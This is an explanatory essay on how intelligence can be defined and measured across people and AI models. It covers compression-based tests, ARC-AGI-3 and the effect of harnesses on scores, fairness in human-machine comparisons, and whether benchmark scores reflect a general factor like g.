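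Chollet's solution was to build puzzles that need only the basic knowledge people have from early childhood, such as what an object is and how to count. He argued that a test of general intelligence should use humans as its frame of reference. His formal definition uses program length, as Legg and Hutter's does, but program length plays little part in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) notes that the designers of the ARC tests made most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by how well people did.

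### Early attempts at a test

Legg and Hutter outlined a practical test in which a computer would generate random programs as environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warned that building such a test is not straightforward, because the measure is "only asymptotically computable". With more computation, the estimate gets closer to the true value but never reaches it.

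José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built a more modest measure, the C-test, in 1998. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but the difficulty of each is calculated rather than based on how many people get it wrong. An easy item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between the series a, z, y, x and the series a, c, e, g.

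To avoid having to compute K, they used Kt, a measure by the mathematician Leonid Levin that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 30 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Someone searching blindly for the pattern would need at most about 2^30 steps, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search. Counting time also makes Kt computable, since the searcher can abandon programs that have run for too long.

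The designers also wanted every item to have one defensible answer, so they rejected series such as a, b, b, c, c. The next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. These two rules are about equally short. Comparing the lengths of rules also partly deals with the polynomial that gives 58, because it is a much longer rule than counting in twos.

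Legg and Hutter reported that the C-test had given sensible results with people, but they objected that a letter series doesn't react to what the test-taker does, whereas success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave an interactive test to people and to a program that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning the value of each action from the rewards that follow. In each environment, the player moved between a few cells in search of rewards. The people and the program got similar scores.

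The researchers took this as a sign that something was wrong with the test, not that a textbook algorithm from the 1980s had reached the human level, and they were surely right. The environments were small and abstract, so people could make little use of language or of what they already knew. But the researchers rejected the result by relying on an earlier judgement that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning. They therefore used people as a standard for checking a test that was defined without reference to people. This is legitimate, since the makers of the first thermometers also checked them against what felt hot and cold.

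### The C-test of 2026

Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test replaces the minimal computer of the original with a language model. The programs are English phrases, each measured in bits according to the probability the model assigns it. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. A pattern such as the order of the planets would need a very long program on a minimal computer, but it takes few bits with a language model that already encodes the planets' names.

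The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, generated rules and the sequences they produce. An automatic check removed any rule that did not give the same sequence each time. The software then increased the number of visible terms until no rival rule of similar complexity fitted them but continued differently. It then searched for the simplest hint that would let the reference machine continue the sequence correctly. An item's difficulty is the complexity of that hint plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the machine used to work out the answer.

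One item cycles through the Michelin star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The 13 visible terms include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next term is umami. Qwen3-14B went back to sweet both without help and with the hint "basic tastes", but succeeded with "5 basic tastes". That hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model used to work out the answer add 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. The models taking the test saw only the 13 terms and had to give the next five, in three separate attempts.

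Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B. Twelve models took the test:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5
- four of Google's Gemini models, two from the Flash line (3.6 and 3.8) and two from the smaller Flash-Lite line (3.1 and 3.5)
- two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B

The Claude results are somewhat hard to interpret because safety filters blocked many items and a substitute model answered them instead. The substitute wrote about two fifths of Fable 5.1's replies.

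The models failed harder items more often. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that each harder item had a lower success rate than the one before. Simpler measures predicted success nearly as well. The number of bits needed to encode the visible terms alone gave −0.68, and with 51 items Hernández-Orallo could not show that the difference was more than chance. The correlation also depended on the reference machine. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, only 32 items could be certified and the correlation fell to −0.53.

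Each model's ability is the difficulty at which it would solve half the items. For Gemini 3.8 Flash this was 143 bits. Across the ten models in both datasets, the abilities had a rank correlation of +0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. This is encouraging for a test made entirely of sequences, though ten models is a small sample.

Hernández-Orallo found flaws in three of the 51 items. In one, the intended rule was to keep only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but every number shown was below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci series fitted just as well. Several models gave the same "wrong" answer. He left the three items in because he had decided not to edit the test by hand. Removing them would have strengthened the correlation to −0.84.

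### Bits as a ratio scale

The test measures difficulty in bits, so it might provide a scale with a unit and a true zero, which the graph of machines catching up lacks. Hernández-Orallo checked this by measuring the same twelve models with three reference machines, the third being Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. If bits form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should multiply every measurement by the same number, as converting miles to kilometres does. If the zero were arbitrary, the conversion would also require adding a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

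The abilities were very nearly proportional. Those measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and the amounts to be added were 7 bits or less, which is within the margin of error of zero. However, two of the twelve models had abilities close to zero on every machine, and they strongly influence the fitted lines. Without them, the zero point is much less certain. Hernández-Orallo presents this as an empirical check, not a proof.

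Even a perfect ratio scale of this kind would not settle what "twice as intelligent" means. A model with an ability of 140 bits has twice the ability of one with 70 bits, but a blind search takes 2^70 times (about 10^21) as long to find a 140-bit pattern as a 70-bit one. Both ratios are correct, so anyone describing the gap between two models in a single phrase has to choose one.

No people took the test, so it cannot yet show whether any of the twelve models is above or below human level. The paper also describes a "supra-intelligence" range of items too hard for present models, but this claim is only about machines and rests on few items. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, was tested on ten items above 190 bits and solved two of them in most of its attempts.

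### A definition meant for comparing people and AI

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants "intelligent" to have the same meaning in "she is more intelligent than he" and "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one". To choose among definitions, he borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that definitions of vague everyday concepts are more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. A definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but far from ordinary usage.

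Chen considers six definitions:

- scores on IQ tests
- solving complex problems
- collecting reward
- adapting to an environment
- learning efficiently
- predicting

He thinks prediction comes closest, but that it doesn't explain how a good predictor benefits. His own proposal, the extended predictive hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

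An advantage of measuring prediction is that it already has a unit, the bit. A system that predicts text well can compress it, and Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people needed about 1. This comparison doesn't require weighing one ability against another. But a program can compress an encyclopedia very well and still be unable to use the information in it, which is why Chen needs the second half of his definition.

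The second half of Chen's definition, gain, is harder to measure than prediction because someone must decide what counts as a benefit. A language model has no obvious interests of its own, so in practice the benefit will be a reward that a tester sets, or the model's usefulness to the people who run it. The definition also needs a rule for combining the two parts. If a model forecasts the weather better than a farmer, but the farmer makes better use of a poorer forecast, they can't be ranked without a rule for how much accuracy is worth how much gain. Chen's proposal is therefore more convincing as a list of what to measure than as a single scale.

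His first criterion, similarity to ordinary usage, also limits how far any such definition can depart from the human case. He criticises existing definitions as anthropocentric, but the ordinary usage of "intelligent" developed around people. A definition that ranked a thermostat above every human would fail this criterion, however exact it was.

### Where the human yardstick goes

Anyone who uses program length to measure intelligence has to choose a reference machine. One option is a minimal computer, which has no information about people built in. Almost everything that people find worth doing takes a very long program to describe on such a machine, and therefore has almost no weight in universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo complains that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the measure, which may be part of the reason Q-learning performed about as well as people in 2011.

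The other way, which the new C-test takes, is to use a reference machine that already knows what people know. Hernández-Orallo says that this ties the descriptions to human culture. The difficulties then make sense to us, but the measure again depends on humans, through the text that the reference machine learned from. The item about tastes is moderately easy because "5 basic tastes" is a familiar phrase in modern English. In a culture that recognises four tastes, or six, the expected answer would be wrong. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and that Western culture dominates them.

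He also measured how much using a machine as the reference favours that machine. He tested Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning on the 28 items that both had certified. Each model's own difficulty figures predicted its successes better than the other's did, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other models, the choice of figures made almost no difference. The three reference machines also ranked the twelve in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 or more.

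The choice of reference machine therefore seems to matter little when all the systems involved learned from much the same text. It might matter a great deal in a comparison with people, who also learned from other things. With these measures, someone still has to choose a standard, in the form of the reference machine. This is better than having a committee choose questions, because the choice is explicit and other researchers can change it and rerun the test. The procedure should also work with a reference machine trained mainly on another language. If people and models from several cultures took both versions of the test and ranked in the same order, that would be good evidence that the scale measures more than familiarity with one body of text.

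## Testing people and machines on equal terms

A test can be unfair even if its definition of intelligence fits any agent. When a person and a machine score differently, the lower scorer may have less of the ability, or something about the test may have hindered its performance. Psychologists who design tests aim for measurement invariance, which means that equal scores indicate equal ability across groups. This is hard to achieve between people and machines.

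### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do when they have to show it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. If they can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, they lack the knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines often ignore this difference.

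Psychologists who study babies and animals have had to distinguish what their subjects know from what they can do. Babies drop their toys, which might suggest that they don't understand gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if they had expected them to fall.

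A similar check on chimpanzees had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The difference remained even when speech wasn't needed, so it probably does reflect a lack of competence.

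The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because anyone can say that a machine knew the answer but was prevented from giving it. This claim is worth taking seriously only if the person making it can identify the obstacle and predict what the machine will do without it. For some purposes, only performance matters. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign can endanger its passengers even if it could have read the sign under better conditions.

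### Firestone's three conditions

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for the obstacles that humans and machines each face. He describes three ways to make such a comparison, with examples from research on neural networks that label pictures.

One way to test people and machines on equal terms is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes that people usually can't see can make a network mislabel a picture. But a network reads the image file directly, whereas people see the picture on a screen with imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that made these networks mistake a cat for a dog also made the picture look more doglike to people, who called it a dog if they saw it only briefly.

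Researchers can also test people under the same limits as machines. Networks confidently label some patterns of noise as familiar objects. A person might describe one such pattern as striped bars on a swirling background, but the network labels it a crossword puzzle because it can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone showed people these patterns and made them choose between labels from the list. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

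Sometimes a fair comparison requires different versions of a task for people and machines, just as psychologists who study how rats and people respond to rewards use different rewards for each. In one image-recognition study, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply if the patch was any smaller. Neural networks shown the same patches got worse only gradually, so the researchers concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks do not. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell just as sharply.

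Firestone thought that one difference remained after all three checks. Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks to judge abstract drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one was inside the other, but they did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Poor eyesight could not explain this, and people and networks had the same two labels to choose from. However, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke and colleagues, 2021) reported that another standard network could learn to do this task well. Even in a fair test, a failure is evidence about the systems tested and how their developers trained them, and the next system may not fail in the same way.

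### Judging machines too harshly or too generously

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner accuses critics of machines of anthropofabulation, his term for the bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. Animal researchers have made this mistake. In some comparisons, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas, and the researchers treated the difference in comfort as unimportant.

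Buckner finds the same bias in common complaints about neural networks. Critics call the networks black boxes, but people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Critics also point out that a person can learn to draw an unfamiliar written character from a single example. Buckner thinks they should count the years that person has already spent reading and writing other characters.

The opposite error is anthropomorphism, crediting nonhumans with human traits on too little evidence. Comparative psychologists guard against it with Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one could explain it. With animals, the lower process might be a reflex or a learned association. With AI models, it is often memory, since the question may have been in the training data.

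These two biases push in opposite directions, so being generally stricter or more lenient with machines would not help. The tester has to check each condition separately.

### What a fair test has to equate

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, is a good example because its designers tested both people and AI models. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

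Instructions are probably the easiest condition to match. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models got the same prompt and the same information about the available actions. The models' prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Neither group was told that this was an ARC test.

It is harder to give people and models the same sensory input. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. The designers argue that the text format is not what holds models back. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0% on a version of one game when it played alone, but 97.1% with extra software from researchers at Duke University. This is good evidence that the model could get what it needed from the text, though the software also let it run code on earlier frames, which may have helped it read them.

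Firestone notes that in some video games, machines may have superhuman reaction times and a constant view of the whole map. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of reaction time because the game waits for the player to move. Thinking time is still unequal, because testers asked people to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30, but limited models by the number of actions. An equal time limit would not have been much fairer, since a data centre can do far more in a minute than a brain can, at least on some tasks.

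To keep a comparison equal, a tester can give tools to both people and machines, or to neither. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also played ARC-AGI-3 in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle fights and predict patrols. The people in the study had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

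Researchers cannot fully match the amount of practice that people and machines have had before a test. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Buckner estimates that Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life. But he argues that we undercount human practice. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and its brain may replay the experience during sleep, so he would count tens of thousands of examples where we would ordinarily count one.

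This is a reasonable correction, and it makes the gap in learning to recognise objects look much smaller. It narrows the gap between Lee and AlphaGo less, because both saw many positions in each game. Lee would still have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times to match the program's total. For language models, there is no common unit for comparing training text with a person's childhood experience. A tester can still give both sides equal practice at the particular task by setting problems that are new to both.

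The problems then have to stay new. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are the correct ARC codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or given any codes. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. Even if a model has not memorised the answers, a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train it on them, so that it needs much less of the adaptability the test is meant to measure. The designers therefore keep most of the new games private and make them unlike the public ones.

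### Errors no person would make

Pictures altered to fool a machine are called adversarial examples. In one case, a network identified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The researchers compared such networks to a Potemkin village, an impressive facade with nothing behind it.

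Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a network misread them, then labelled each picture with the misreading. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures did fairly well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, even though people don't notice them. Buckner concludes that it is hard to say why only the features people can see should count towards intelligence.

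Later work suggests that the patterns are less useful than this implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found that the patterns helped networks that learned from labelled pictures but were of little use to networks that learned in several other ways. There is also more evidence that altered pictures affect people too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that when people compared subtly altered pictures, the changes biased their choices in the same direction as the networks'.

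Adversarial errors seem to reflect a different way of seeing more than a complete inability to see. Part of the difference comes from training. Many networks call a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, because they rely on texture more than shape. After Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, the networks called it a cat. But when the task is to name what is in a photograph, people decide which answers are right, so a network that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong. Such errors also matter in practice, since a sticker on a stop sign could make a car mistake it for a speed limit sign.

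### The quality of human baselines

A comparison can also be unreliable because of how the people were tested. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines, the human scores against which researchers compare AI models. It concludes that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim that their models are superhuman. The paper recommends planning a human baseline as carefully as the test of the model, and provides a checklist for designing, running and reporting one.

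For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 to play games for 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. People had one attempt at each game they played. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's separate report on the human data gives 458. Participants played 414 candidate games. A game could qualify for the benchmark only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

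This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games. It means that some people solved each game, though many others did not. ARC Prize published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The figures for all 25 add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, calculates from the published data that the average person scored 53% or lower on the previous test in the series, whose puzzles were all "solvable" by people.

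A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. The tester divides this baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result, so a model that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%. A model's game also ends if it uses five times the baseline, so a model that could solve every level in six times as many actions as people would score zero.

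momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, an online comment, calls the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. That is too harsh, given that ARC Prize published both its method and the recordings of people playing the public games. But the criticism of the headline is fair. A reader who sees 100% next to "humans" will naturally take it for the score of an ordinary person, which is the inflated standard that Buckner warned about.

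### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its designers planned to report official scores without a harness, the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools. They feared that scores achieved with a clever harness would reflect its developers' intelligence as well as the model's. The Duke harness helped Opus 4.6 a lot in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

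Even the simplest test needs software to pass moves back and forth, though, and that software affects what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the oldest of these disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize soon saw an even larger effect in its own tests.

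In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private set of 55 games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
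| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better on the second harness with reasoning set to "none" than on the first with reasoning at the maximum. When the model's earlier reasoning was kept, the setting hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort working out the game again at every move. TNW also admits that its launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

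The Provider Adapter harness is closer than the Standard one to a person's conditions when it comes to memory. Someone who guesses on the third move that the purple block opens a door still remembers the guess on the fourth, without writing it down. To put a person in the Standard condition, we would have to erase their thoughts after each move and hand them a log of the game with a few of their own notes. The Provider Adapter isn't an exact match either, because a model can keep a far more detailed record than a person can, and the people in the study had nothing to write on.

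ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all models alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Equal treatment is a good reason to use it for comparing models with each other. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers object that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it. This objection matters when comparing Astra with its rivals, but much less when comparing it with people, because rival developers can't use people's memories either. The designers' original worry about clever software doesn't seem to apply, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game.

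On the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's summary says this beats "the median tested human", but the baseline is the median of only those who finished the level, which is a higher standard than the median of everyone tested. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games are harder for people too, so the average person would probably score lower on them. If so, Astra outscored the average person even on the Standard harness.

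The people had never seen anything from the benchmark, but the games may not have been entirely new to Astra, because the public ones had been online for more than five months when it came out. ARC Prize tries not to credit models that have prepared specially for the test, but *ARC-AGI-3* promises this only "to the extent possible".

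## Whether different abilities form one general ability

Even a perfectly fair set of tests gives only a list of scores. Those scores place people and machines on a single scale only if high scores on different tests tend to go together. They do in people; for example, someone with a large vocabulary tends to have a better memory than average and to be quicker at arithmetic. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 would mean that one score did not help predict another, and 1 would mean that it predicted the other exactly.

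### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and explained it by proposing that each test partly measures one general ability, which he called g, and partly something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory reproduce all three correlations when multiplied in pairs (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for instance). The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, which here is 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of about 50%. With more tests, usually no set of loadings fits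 exactly, so a computer looks for the set that fits best.

In real data from people, the general factor (g) usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. That is a lot for a single number, but at least half of the variation comes from narrower abilities and luck, so two people with the same g can have quite different ability profiles.

Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. It tends to give higher percentages because it doesn't exclude the variation specific to each test. For five tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5, it gives 60%, while Spearman's model gives 50%.

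### What the factor is

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or treating a mathematical summary as a real thing in the head. He imagined measuring his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies over ten years. All five would rise, so a principal component analysis would find a strong first component, but that component would mean nothing. He also pointed out that the correlations between test scores can be described using several separate abilities and no general one, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone had shown in the 1930s.

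Psychometricians such as Arthur Jensen replied that scientists often work with quantities they can't observe directly, and that g should be judged by what it predicts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence for their side. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health. Thurstone's separate abilities also correlate with each other, so factor analysis of those abilities produces a general factor again. Gould's turtle example has no comparable evidence behind it. These findings show that g is more than a product of the arithmetic, but they don't show what causes it.

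The correlation between people's scores on different mental tests may not have a single cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores would correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of abilities. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the correlation found in people, although no general ability is involved. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities that start out separate strengthen each other as a child grows up. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

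Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a capacity that would explain the pattern. Someone who only wants to rank people can ignore this distinction, but it matters when comparing people with machines. If g were the amount of a single thing, we could look for that thing in a machine, but if it comes from the way children develop, we have no particular reason to expect machines to have the same bundle of abilities.

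### The ladder of animals

Comparative psychologists had a similar argument about animals decades ago. In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues ranked living species from fish through rats, cats and monkeys to people, and treated the ranking as the course of evolution. But evolution branches, so monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats, and all these lineages have been evolving for equally long. Even if scores rose steadily from rat to cat to monkey, they would not show one quantity growing over time. This argument allows ranking species on a particular task, but counts against treating them as stages on the way to humans. People risk the same mistake when they describe an AI model as having reached the level of a mouse or a schoolchild.

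In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans, whom he set apart because of language. He argued that when a goldfish fails at something a rat can learn, it may not have noticed the signal or wanted the food enough. Critics replied, with some justice, that anyone can always suggest another explanation of this kind, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

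Researchers have looked for general factors within individual species. In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that a factor in test scores needs further validation before it counts as general intelligence, especially in primates. Ilić and Gignac mention studies reporting such factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A general factor within a species helps to rank its members, but separate factors in dogs and deer don't help to rank a dog against a deer.

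### General factors among AI models

Researchers have run the same analysis on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in a much larger sample, but they had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading before their statistical model fitted the data well.

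More recent analyses have mostly found one dominant dimension. Krakauer found one in a small set of well-known models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one and cites it as evidence that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
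| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

These percentages are higher than the usual human figure, but they don't show that models have more general minds than people, because the percentage depends on how similar the tests are. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were all verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The scores were also unusually reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired.

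The share falls with a broader set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component captures about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its index is probably the best-known attempt to put all major models on one scale.

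The index now uses 41 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts that a model will score higher the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middle model links the other two. The method depends on one number describing each model well enough, and for language models it often does. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79).

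The order of scores on the index is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. On both scales, the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

### Ability, scale or shared training

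Gould's turtle example, which shows that things can correlate just because they all increase over time, also applies to AI models. Developers have improved their models in almost every way at once, so newer models tend to do better on nearly any task. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores spread over a long period will correlate more highly for this reason. To remove the effect, Krakauer compared each score with what he would expect from the model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Time therefore seems to explain some of the pattern but not most of it, though 19 models is a small sample.

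Model size is another possible cause. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and explained about a quarter of its variation. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so adjusting for release date does not remove the effect of size.

The models were also trained on much the same text. A model trained on more or better material about law, medicine and arithmetic will do better on all three, even if nothing it learned about law helps with arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise gained from training, so they named it "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

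Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, developers work on each ability separately and improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

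Some evidence points to separate abilities. Epoch AI found a weak second component on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks that take many steps but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If a single ability determined performance on both, the same training shouldn't be associated with a gain in one and a loss in the other.

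Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. He also points out that after he removed the first component, most of the correlations between benchmarks turned negative, averaging −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce roughly this result. The component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. With five benchmarks, that makes the average correlation about −0.25.

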